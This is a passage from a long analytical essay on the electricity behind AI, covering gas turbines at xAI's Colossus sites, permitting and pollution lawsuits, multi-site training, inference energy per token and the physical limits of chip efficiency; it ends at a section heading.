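xAI used gas turbines at Colossus 1 mainly as a temporary power source until the site was connected to the grid. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at the peak, although the site's original permit covered 15. The grid connection now appears to provide 300 MW. xAI has since removed most of the turbines, leaving 12 with a combined capacity of about 198 MW.

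Colossus 2 has no grid power. In mid-May 2026, Cleanview counted 59 turbines for it just across the Mississippi border, totaling about 1.3 GW. The previous year, SemiAnalysis had reported that Solaris, xAI's main turbine supplier, expected to have just over 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. xAI therefore installed a similar amount about a year sooner, probably with some machines from other suppliers. This capacity leaves little to spare, since the 946 MW of computing equipment that Epoch saw in June would need 1.32 GW at full load with Epoch's default overhead.

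The turbines average only 22 MW each. A utility would normally prefer a combined-cycle plant, which uses the exhaust heat from a large gas turbine to drive a second, steam-powered one and so gets more electricity from the same gas. But Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* puts the wait for combined-cycle turbines at up to seven years. Developers have bought almost anything else that burns gas:

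| Equipment | Size of each unit | Buyer or site |
|---|---|---|
| Piston engines | About 4 MW | Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas (more than 670 engines) |
| Solar Titan 130 turbine | 16.5 MW | Colossus 1 and 2 |
| Solar Titan 350 turbine | 35 MW | Colossus 2 |
| ProEnergy PE6000 turbine | 50 MW | Colossus 2 (permitted, not installed by May) |
| Doosan large turbine | 380 MW | xAI (five on order) |

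Crusoe, the company building Abilene, bought 29 turbines derived from aircraft engines. Other developers did the same, and the wait for these turbines also grew quickly. On-site gas lets developers avoid the queue for a grid connection only while there is some type of engine that other buyers haven't turned to yet.

The turbines are affordable. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, and it had already ordered another $925 million worth for delivery through 2029. The two purchases equal about 8% of the capital cost of Colossus 2, close to the share that supporters of the price view expect.

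Abilene fits that view less well. Crusoe's chief executive said that its data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips. An ordinary building with a grid connection costs $9 to $11 billion per gigawatt. At $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt, turbines would account for only about $2 billion of the difference. The rest may come from rushed construction, repairs, or differences in what the figures include. If the whole premium is real, it adds about a quarter to Epoch's estimate of the site's cost per gigawatt, including chips. An AI cloud business would need about ten months' revenue to cover it.

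It is also unclear what developers gained by paying the premium. Crusoe finished the first two buildings at Abilene within a year of starting vertical construction, the fastest Cleanview has measured, but a 200 MW substation next to them was already large enough to supply both. In its first winter, the site went offline for days at a time because of faults in its power and cooling equipment. New Carlisle, which runs on ordinary grid power, became the first gigawatt site.

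### Pollution and permits

Gas turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases. In a 2025 analysis for TIME that Ostrovsky cites, University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near Colossus 1 after xAI installed its turbines, which reportedly lacked pollution controls.

In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP, the Southern Environmental Law Center and the environmental law group Earthjustice sued over the gas turbines that power Colossus 2. Mississippi's regulator exempts turbines on trailers from permits for up to a year because they are mobile. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that federal law counts them as stationary, since they can't move under their own power. The NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, and xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently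 function" without them. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives the alleged emissions as more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that a judge has refused to dismiss the case. The ruling doesn't decide who is right, but a company that loses such a case could lose a site's only source of power. In March the state approved 41 permanent turbines totalling 1.2 GW, which would remove part of the risk. However, xAI had installed none by mid-May, and opponents have appealed against that permit.

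Other sites have stalled at an earlier stage. In March 2026, New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to a planned 2.45 GW Stargate site. In New Jersey, a developer ordered 400 MW of engines from a Norwegian cruise-ship engine maker but could not get an air permit to run them. The choice of state matters a great deal, since the first gas plant in Abilene, Texas, got its permit in six days.

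### Data centres that cut their load at peak times

Data centres can also get connected sooner by agreeing to draw less power in a grid's busiest hours. Norris and colleagues (2025) at Duke University estimate that this would make room for 76 GW of new demand, assuming that new customers give up 0.25% of their yearly energy use. That equals 22 hours of complete shutdown or 44 hours at half power.

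This would be a very good bargain for a developer. Colossus 2's capital costs $24.5 million a day, so 22 idle hours a year would cost roughly $22 million. Opening the site one month earlier would be worth more than the cost of 30 years of such interruptions.

The 76 GW depends on several assumptions:

- Operators actually cut their load every time the grid asks, including at sites serving customers, who tend to want answers during the same hot afternoons.
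- Existing plants can run for many more hours a year than they do now, with enough gas and within their pollution permits.
- Data centres go where there is spare capacity and the local lines can carry it.
- Grid planners trust the promise enough to leave new power plants unbuilt.

This gain is also available only once. American AI sites could need 100 GW by the end of the decade, which would use up all of it, and each further gigawatt would require longer interruptions or new plants.

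Ostrovsky remarks that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy, and in July 2026 he described only early proposals for solving the technical problems. Colossus 1 does something similar. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, from October 2025, reports that the site uses grid electricity outside peak hours and its own generators during peak hours. This relieves the grid as much as stopping the chips would, but xAI has to own a second power supply. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site's IT power at 340 MW, or about 476 MW with the default overhead. Its turbines and batteries can together provide about 318 MW, and the batteries run down within hours. Without grid power, the site would have to shed about a third of its full load.

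### Training one model at several sites

A developer that can't get 10 GW at one site might get it by splitting training across twenty. The usual method is data parallelism, in which every site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of training text. Each site then calculates a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training sets). The sites average their gradients, all make the same adjustment, and start the next batch.

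Waiting for the exchange is the cost. With the sites joined in a ring, the time it takes is roughly

**exchange time = cable length × 5 microseconds per km + parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth**

Epoch worked through an example of a 10 GW training run split across 23 sites (its summary mentions a dozen). The sites stretch from Illinois to Georgia, each next to a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring connects them, so the signal delay is 24 milliseconds. Epoch assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters and links that carry 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. At 16 bits per parameter, sending the gradients takes 192 milliseconds. Together, the signal delay and the transfer take about 220 milliseconds, under 5% of the roughly 5 seconds that the sites need to process a batch, so a 100-day run would take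 at most five days longer. Fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

The result is sensitive to batch size. Epoch assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, extrapolating from research on much smaller runs. DeepSeek's V3 model was trained on batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches that small, the sites would finish each one in 0.27 seconds and then spend almost as long exchanging gradients, unless they could do both at once. The run could take up to 80% longer.

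Google researchers developed DiLoCo, a method that lets sites exchange far less data by having each train by itself for a while before they combine their results. A newer version also lets the other sites continue when one fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this version cut the required bandwidth from 198 to 0.84 gigabits a second in simulations with eight data centres. The team also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In other tests, models trained with the method scored 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

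The four-region run was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links, but *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", since nobody had tried to provide more bandwidth. The model was also 1/6,000 the size of the one in Epoch's example. Adding sites has a limited effect on the bandwidth needed. In a simple ring of n sites, it is proportional to 2(n − 1)/n, so going from two sites to eight raises it by 75%, and it stays below double the two-site level however many more are added.

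Companies already split training across sites on a smaller scale. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, and Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a direct link that lets two of its largest AI sites train models together. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility.

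A training run split across several sites still needs enough electricity in total. The gas plants in Epoch's example have spare capacity because they run mainly at peak times. The largest, in Maryland, generates 2% of its potential annual output. If a data centre used such a plant all year, the grid would lose that supply on the hottest days unless the data centre agreed to cut its load. Epoch acknowledges that these plants probably wouldn't be available and uses them only to indicate how much power could be found nearby. It still concludes that power is unlikely to slow AI scaling much, and expects companies to seek the largest single sites they can get before accepting the complications of using many sites.

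### The 2024 forecast

In August 2024 Epoch AI forecast that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the first constraint. Epoch started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts each, including cooling, those chips needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected chips to become 4 times more efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers to halve the power needed, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or close to 6 GW. Later forecasts are nearer 10 GW, partly because they assume shorter runs.

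Epoch assumed that American data-centre capacity would grow by 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030. Other computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run could use 8 GW across several sites. Allowing for uncertainty, Epoch estimated a range of 2 to 45 GW for a run across several sites, or 1 to 5 GW for one on a single campus.

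Supply has grown faster than Epoch forecast. Growth from 3 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030 is 47% a year, which would have produced about 9.5 GW by the end of 2026. If the United States has half of the world's AI capacity, as EPRI assumed for 2025, it now has perhaps 17 GW of IT power. Even the low end of the range for the world total implies about 10 GW. Epoch had deliberately assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts predicted, which proved too cautious. This is the best evidence in the record for the price view, because a careful forecast treated power as the tightest limit and developers then got more power than it allowed.

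Epoch also expected that by 2030 powering the chips would cost 40% as much as buying them, because computing per dollar was improving faster than computing per watt. Since then, computing per watt has been improving faster than computing per dollar.

The forecast for a single campus has held up so far, with three sites at or near the bottom of its 1 to 5 GW range four years early. The forecast of a training run using 2 × 10²⁹ operations is still untested. Such a run would be 400 times larger than that of Grok 4, the largest known in October 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

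The power needed for such a training run depends heavily on its length. At Colossus 2's efficiency and 40% utilisation, a 100-day run would need about 25 GW of IT power. Four more years of efficiency gains at 1.35 times a year would cut that to 7.6 GW. Also stretching the run to 8.6 months, about the longest that makes sense, would reduce it to 2.9 GW, not much more than the power of the largest site now under construction.

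### From one gigawatt to ten

Developers have powered sites of about a gigawatt in roughly two years, in different states and by different means. The ordinary queue for a large grid connection took nearly five years.

Developers' record so far does not show that anyone can supply 5 or 10 GW at the same pace. After their first buildings opened, New Carlisle added about 40 MW a month, Abilene 55 and Colossus 2 about 90. At 90 MW a month, a site would take more than four years to reach 5 GW and more than nine to reach 10 GW. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 GW in the second quarter of 2028, at least seven months later than Epoch projected in 2025. The five largest planned sites total 9.1 GW of IT power and belong to five different companies.

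If the single-site power record that Epoch AI tracks kept doubling every ten months, it would rise from 1,246 MW in late November 2026 to about 4.3 GW by the time the Wisconsin site is finished, nearly twice that site's planned capacity. Either the trend will soon slow, or someone will soon start a much larger site and build it very fast. Epoch lists a project only once construction has begun, so its list can't rule out the second possibility.

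Transmission also gets harder, because the highest-capacity power lines in the United States carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances, while a 10 GW site would need roughly 14 GW with cooling and losses. The head of NextEra, the country's largest utility, said in 2024 that some places could support a 1 GW data centre but that finding one for 5 GW would be difficult. Generating power from gas on site avoids the need for these lines, but 14 GW would take more than 600 turbines of the average size at Colossus 2, and probably a major new pipeline.

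A developer can instead build ten gigawatt-scale sites at once and link them. No project would need to be bigger than existing ones, but all ten would compete for the same turbines, transformers and electricians. The world's AI data centres added roughly 20 GW of capacity in the past year, so one 14 GW training network would have taken about 70% of it. If capacity keeps doubling every year, the same network would take less than a tenth of what the industry adds in 2030.

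## What running models at scale requires

Training a model ends after a few months, but running it takes power for as long as people use it. The deferral argument therefore works only if a developer has enough power both to train the first AGI and to run enough copies of it to matter. A single copy would be easy to power. Even one that needed 100 kilowatts (kW) would use less than half the power of a Vera Rubin rack. The number of copies a developer could run depends largely on how much energy each one uses to produce its output.

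### Reading the whole model for every token

A language model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. To write each token, the chip has to read the model's weights (its parameters) from memory, and it uses each weight only briefly. When reading a prompt, however, the chip can process all the tokens together and use each weight many times. Arithmetic speed therefore usually limits how fast a chip reads a prompt, while memory speed limits how fast it writes the answer.

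Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, works out the energy for a model with 7 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, assuming that memory takes 20 picojoules (pJ) per bit:

**7 billion parameters × 16 bits × 20 pJ = 2.24 joules per token**

At that rate, reading the weights alone would take about 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) for a 500-token answer to one user, and leading models are much larger.

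The 20 pJ per bit is high for current data-centre memory. With HBM3E, at 3 pJ per bit, reading the same weights would take 0.34 joules. But a chip serving one user also draws power while it waits for data. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured 4.03 joules per token for a whole H100 running Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger model, for a single user. Reading the weights probably accounts for only about a tenth of that, so Li's figure is a reasonable guide to the total energy but not to how it is divided.

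### Serving many users together

A chip can read each weight once and use it to generate the next token for many users, whose requests form a batch. The table divides Li's 2.24 joules for reading the weights among the users in a batch, then adds the energy for arithmetic, which the chip must do separately for each user. Each token takes about 14 billion operations, or 0.014 joules at the H100's measured 1 pJ per operation. The last column gives Verma's measurements for short mathematics problems.

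| Users in the batch | Reading weights, per token | Arithmetic, per token | Measured on an H100 (8B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 J | 0.014 J | 4.03 J |
| 16 | 0.14 J | 0.014 J | 0.29 J |
| 64 | 0.035 J | 0.014 J | 0.091 J |
| 300 | 0.007 J | 0.014 J | – |

Serving 64 users together cut the measured energy per token by a factor of 44. Most of this saving comes from the first few dozen users. In *TokenPowerBench* (2025), processing 256 requests together instead of 32 saved only about 25% on a model with 70 billion parameters.

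Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates the batch size at which reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic:

**balance point = bytes per parameter × operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes read per second)**

An H100 does about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second and reads 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second from memory, so computation takes as long as reading the model's weights when a batch has about 295 requests. In this simple case, a larger batch makes every user wait longer without reducing the chip time per token.

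Many chips run out of memory before they reach that point. Each user needs a separate key-value cache, a stored record of the conversation that the chip rereads for every new token. By Patel and Singh's figures, Llama 3 8B has 16 gigabytes (GB) of weights, and its cache takes 0.54 GB for a conversation of 4,000 tokens or 17.2 GB for one of 128,000. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, which leaves room, after the weights, for about 119 of the short conversations but only three of the long ones. If the chip and its share of the site use 2 kW, that is 17 watts per user for the short conversations and almost 700 for the long ones.

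An AGI working on a long project would probably need to keep a lot of text in its cache, so it might benefit much less from batching than a chatbot. Better model designs can help. Patel and Singh describe a method used by DeepSeek that shrinks the cache roughly tenfold.

Long prompts also reduce the saving from serving requests together, because the chip has to process each prompt separately. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, tested answers of ten tokens. Serving 16 requests together cut energy per token by a factor of 6.3 with 512-token prompts, but by a factor of only 1.17 with 4,000-token prompts.

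Adding chips can save energy by letting a system serve more requests at once. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that one H100 could serve 64 requests at a time with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, while two could serve 2,048, which cut the lowest energy per token by 68%. When the number of simultaneous requests stayed the same, adding chips usually made answers faster but used more energy.

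Generating tokens faster also takes more chip time per token. In a simplified model with short conversations, Erdil finds that generating tokens as fast as possible takes about three times as much chip time per token as the most efficient arrangement. Beyond that point, communication delays between chips outweigh the gain from adding more. A developer could therefore run fewer, faster copies of an AGI, but could not keep speeding them up just by giving each one more hardware.

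### Energy per request

Energy per token is a poor guide to the energy a whole task takes. In one of Vellaisamy and colleagues' tests, lengthening answers from 10 to 512 tokens cut energy per token by 90%, because the chip spread the work of reading the prompt over more output. Energy per request still rose fivefold, from 74 to 371 joules.

Published figures for whole requests also cover different things. The table combines Ostrovsky's estimate with figures in the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). The IEA's own four estimates all use the same 70-billion-parameter model.

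| Request | Energy | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt (Google, 2025) | 0.24 Wh | Running the model, including idle machines |
| Average ChatGPT query (OpenAI, 2025) | 0.34 Wh | No published method |
| 100-word prompt to a free chatbot (Ostrovsky) | 0.6 Wh | Running the model and a share of its development |
| Plain text answer (IEA) | 0.05 Wh | AI chips only |
| Answer with reasoning (IEA) | 7.6 Wh | AI chips only |
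| Agent without reasoning (IEA) | 1.1 Wh | AI chips only |
| Agent with reasoning (IEA) | 50 Wh | AI chips only |

Here "reasoning" means that the model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, and the IEA assumes that each task takes four to six calls to the model.

The agent's 50 Wh is not directly comparable with the 0.6 Wh figure, because only the smaller figure includes development and the rest of the data centre. Ritchie notes that including the whole site could double the IEA's numbers. But the IEA started from AI Energy Score, a benchmark that handles one request at a time, and Chung and colleagues argue that this inflates energy use. With efficient batching on Nvidia's B200, they measured an average of 4,625 joules, or 1.3 Wh, for answers with reasoning. That is about a sixth of the IEA's 7.6 Wh, although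 the models and questions differed. Reducing the agent's 50 Wh in the same proportion and then doubling it to cover the site gives about 17 Wh.

Real agents often make far more than six calls, and *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) describes sessions with hundreds. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated from his coding agents' logs that his median session used about 0.6 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and his average day 3.0 kWh, according to Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. The daily figure could be from 1.2 to 5.9 kWh, depending on how much energy the chips use to reread stored text. Fast Company Middle East reports that he typed 1,138 prompts in eight weeks, which works out to at most about 150 Wh per prompt. The IEA's 50 Wh may therefore be too low for the tasks heavy users now give agents, though it may be too high for a short task on a well-run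 site.

### How many systems a gigawatt can run

If each copy of an AGI used 10 kW, including its share of cooling, 1 GW could run 100,000 copies continuously. At 1 kW each, it could run 1 million. Both power figures are illustrative, and the actual power per copy would depend partly on how many copies share each set of weights.

The next table compares them with the American workforce of roughly 160 million people. A system that never stops works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 people working 40 hours each. The comparison assumes that an hour of an AGI's work is worth an hour of a person's.

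| Power per system | Systems on 1 GW | Power to match the workforce's hours | Compared with average US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | 1,000,000 | 38 GW | 7% |
| 10 kW | 100,000 | 381 GW | 74% |
| 100 kW | 10,000 | 3,810 GW | 7.4 times |

Inefficient systems look much better in the wage comparison than when their power use is compared with the electricity supply. At 10 kW each, they would be cheap enough for employers to want a great many, but matching the country's working hours would take about three-quarters of its electricity. At 100 kW each, they could still compete with experienced professionals, but 1 GW would run only 10,000 of them. That might be enough to change a field of research, but not most people's jobs.

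The earlier estimates of an AGI's computing needs cover an even wider range. 1 GW could run 6.7 million systems at the 150 watts implied by Byrnes's estimate, but only 2,200 at the 450 kW implied by the Metaculus median. For comparison, Hausfather's 3.0 kWh a day averages 375 watts over eight hours, but his agents did only part of one person's job and needed him to direct them.

### How AI's power is divided

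Epoch AI, working with EPRI, estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each used roughly a third of AI's power. In April 2026 the IEA wrote that the balance had "already shifted decisively from training to inference". Agents became much more popular in between, which may explain part of the difference. Companies don't publish the data needed to check either claim.

If development takes two-thirds of the total, Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh per prompt would include about 0.2 Wh for producing the answer, close to Google's 0.24 Wh. This is only a rough check, because development's share could be quite different for free chatbots.

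Chatbot questions account for little of AI's electricity use. Ritchie, following the IEA, assumes that people send 10 billion text queries a day at a generous 1 Wh each, which comes to 3.65 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, or about 2% of the 155 TWh that AI data centres used in 2025. Final training runs don't explain the rest, since Grok 4's took only 0.31 TWh. Ritchie thinks much of the remainder goes to AI inside other services, such as search summaries, advertising and social media feeds. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) supports this with an estimate that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

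### Many sites, but the same chips

Inference is easier to spread across the country than training is. One user's request doesn't depend on another's, so each site can hold its own copy of the model and answer requests without the constant exchange of gradients that training needs. A site 3,000 km away adds about 15 milliseconds in each direction, which hardly matters for an answer that takes several seconds to write. A company could therefore run a million systems on a hundred 10-megawatt sites, each using a small amount of spare grid capacity, without needing a gigawatt connection at any one of them.

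This makes it easier to find power but doesn't reduce the total needed, and the sites still need chips that developers could otherwise use for training. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of chip time rose by about 30% in early 2026 as demand for agents grew. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, where xAI had trained Grok 4, and part of Colossus 2.

Because training and inference share hardware, a developer that has trained an AGI could also switch its training chips to running copies of it. If inference had been using a third of the developer's power, switching everything would triple the number of copies but stop work on the next model. The developer could then rent chips from others. OpenAI used an estimated 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so taking over every other chip would let a company in that position expand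 by a factor of only seven to ten. Further growth would require new sites or lower energy use per copy.

### The first system and wide use

The power each copy of an AGI uses matters little for forecasting when the first AGI will exist, provided that developers can train it, but it matters for forecasting when AGI will do a large share of the world's work. Suppose a developer has 5 GW to run its new AGI, more than twice OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, and "wide use" means 10 million systems. If they ran continuously, these systems would work as many hours as 42 million people. The table assumes that the developer's power doubles every year. The last column also assumes that software becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year and chips 1.35 times as efficient.

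| Power per system at first | Systems at first | Wait for 10 million if only power grows | Wait if efficiency also improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | 5 million | 1 year | 4 months |
| 10 kW | 500,000 | 4.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 100 kW | 50,000 | 7.6 years | 2.8 years |

The first AGI arrives on the same day in every row. Each tenfold increase in the power a system needs then delays wide use by 3.3 years if only the power supply grows, or by 1.2 years if efficiency also improves. The 1.2-year figure is slightly too low, because better chips help only as developers install them. Software could also improve faster than the table assumes. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the longest wait in the last column would be under two years, though a new AGI's efficiency might not improve as quickly.

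Supporters of deferral can reply that even the 50,000 systems in the bottom row would work as many hours as 210,000 people, and that the developer could have them all work on improving efficiency first. That could shorten the wait considerably. But the systems would need chips to test their ideas, and every chip used for an experiment would leave less power for running copies.

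## How much more efficient hardware can become

Physics and manufacturing limit how much an AGI could cut its own energy use by improving its hardware. The deferral argument assumes that large gains will still be available after AGI exists. If chips were already near their limits, later savings would have to come from software.

### Landauer's bound

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information always releases some heat. A memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only one. This lowers the cell's entropy, a measure of how many states a system could be in, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Heat Q released at temperature T raises their entropy by Q ÷ T, and therefore

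**Q ≥ kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit**

at 300 kelvin, or 27°C.

An H100 uses about 250 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit for each 16-bit operation, but an operation erases many bits. Adding two 16-bit numbers and keeping only the sum turns 32 bits into about 17. A real circuit also discards intermediate results, because most of its logic gates take two bits and output one. If an operation erased 1,000 bits, the H100 would still use about 250,000 times the minimum energy.

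A chip running at that bound would be useless because thermal noise would keep flipping its bits. In a simple model, a switch held in place by an energy barrier E fails with probability e^(−E/kT). An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and if a tenth of them switch in each of its 1.83 billion cycles a second, a barrier of 20 kT would allow about 30 billion errors a second. A barrier of 40 kT would allow about 60 errors a second, and one of 100 kT practically none. Mamaluy and colleagues therefore put the practical minimum at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules (aJ) per switch, though neural networks tolerate some errors, so hardware for them might use less. A modern transistor takes 30 to 50 aJ per switch, roughly 100 times that minimum, and charging the chip's wires takes additional energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls Landauer-scale limits "conceptual yardsticks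 far beyond current hardware".

### The limits of conventional chips

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, which Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, gives a more practical estimate. CMOS is the transistor technology in almost all present chips. The paper considers three losses: switching transistors, charging wires and leakage. It drops leakage from the final model because newer transistor shapes have made it very small. The rest is

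**energy per operation = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per metre × voltage²**

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu assumed one wire per switch and estimated how far each quantity could improve. The table compares their ranges with present values. The energy per switch comes from Mamaluy and colleagues.

| Quantity | Possible at the limit | Present chips |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | – |
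| Energy per switch | 0.03 to 1 aJ | 30 to 50 aJ |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | About 240 nm |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 20 to 200 pF | About 200 pF |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | About 0.7 V |

They then drew values at random from these ranges many times. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or 0.21 femtojoules (fJ, thousandths of a picojoule) per operation. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation would take 16 times as much energy, or 3.4 fJ. The H100 uses about 710 fJ for the same operation, so there is room for a 207-fold improvement.

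If efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, the remaining room for improvement would last about 16 years from 2023. The estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of five, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be from 40-fold to 1,000-fold, which would take 11 to 21 years.

The central figure requires much better wires than the industry expects soon. In the industry roadmap that the paper cites, wire capacitance stays flat for 15 years and transistor spacing shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. With 190-nanometre wires, today's capacitance, 0.6 volts and 300 switches, a 4-bit operation would take about 4 fJ. That is only 11 times better than the H100 on the same scale, and hardware would reach it by about 2030 if efficiency improved by a factor of 1.4 a year.

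### What newer chips have used up

Nvidia's Rubin has achieved only a small part of the possible 207-fold improvement in energy efficiency. The table uses Rubin's reported power of 2,300 watts and adjusts the central estimate of the limit for each number format.

| Format | H100 | Rubin | Central limit | Room left after Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 710 fJ | 580 fJ | 3.4 fJ | 170-fold |
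| 8-bit | 350 fJ | 130 fJ | 0.85 fJ | 150-fold |
| 4-bit | – | 66 fJ | 0.21 fJ | 310-fold |

In 8-bit work, Rubin is 2.7 times as efficient as the H100, a gain of about 28% a year since 2022. In 16-bit work, it is only 1.2 times as efficient as the H100 and less efficient than the B200, which uses 440 fJ per operation. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) notes that Rubin does not beat Nvidia's previous generation on every measure of operations per joule, because its power consumption rose so much.

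Some later estimates allow much less improvement. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the floor for CMOS at around 100 fJ per operation. It cites Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, but their central figure for 16-bit operations is about 30 times lower. Rubin's 4-bit operations already take less than 100 fJ, so the 100 fJ floor can't apply to such low-precision operations.

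Mamaluy and colleagues also doubt that better digital switches can perform an 8-bit multiplication and addition for much less than 100 fJ, the energy of 2,500 switching events at 40 aJ each. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu get a much lower limit because they assume a future switch will take at most 1 aJ. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut the energy per switching event by a factor of 12, and the rest of the reduction would have to come from smaller transistors. Laboratory circuits have worked best at around 0.2 volts, but another analysis they cite argues that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts.

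The US Department of Energy has set a target of making microelectronics 100 times more efficient within ten years and 1,000 times more efficient within twenty. Efficiency would have to multiply by 1.58 each year to meet the ten-year target and by 1.41 each year to meet the twenty-year target. The twenty-year target would continue the recent trend in AI chips but exceed the central estimate of what conventional chips can do.

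A further tenfold gain looks likely, and a hundredfold gain is possible if voltages fall substantially. If AGI arrives within a few years, most of the remaining hardware gains will therefore still lie ahead, which is a premise of the deferral argument, but achieving them would probably take until about 2040. The 1,000 GW training run considered earlier would need about 3.5 GW if all its chips reached the central 8-bit limit and the rest of the site improved by the same factor. If efficiency improved 1.4 times a year, this would take 17 years.

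### How chips compare with the brain

People often cite the brain's 20 watts as evidence that much more efficient hardware is possible. The strength of this evidence depends on how much computation the brain does with that power. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates this mainly from signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals another. Each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, and reproducing the signal's effect might take 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying these ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

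Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. Landauer's principle supports a ceiling of about that size, since a brain using 20 watts at body temperature could erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

The next table shows how much power Colossus 2 would need to match each rate at 40% utilisation, including cooling. The last column is the central limit for 8-bit chips divided by the brain's operations per joule.

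| Operations per second | Power at Colossus 2 | Multiple of the brain's power | Efficiency of the best conventional chip, relative to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 15 W | 0.75 | 2,400 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.5 kW | 75 | 24 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 150 kW | 7,500 | 0.24 times |
| 10²¹ | 1.5 GW | 75 million | 0.00002 times |

Estimates of how efficient chips are compared with the brain depend mostly on how much computation the brain is assumed to do. At the low end of Carlsmith's main range for the brain's computation, today's chips are already slightly more efficient than the brain, while at the high end conventional chips could never quite match it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain's present advantage at roughly 30 to 3,000 times. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, assume the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would make its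 advantage 75,000 times.

Counting a system's parts can greatly overstate the useful work it does. Carlsmith points out that someone who didn't understand Nvidia's V100 chip might count one operation per transistor per clock cycle, or 2 × 10¹⁹ a second, when the chip does about 10¹⁴. An undiscovered mechanism in neurons would instead mean that the brain does more computation than estimated. Carlsmith's figures also leave out memory. A processor that can perform 10¹³ operations a second might still be unable to store as much as a brain does.

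### The dispute over Cannell's essay

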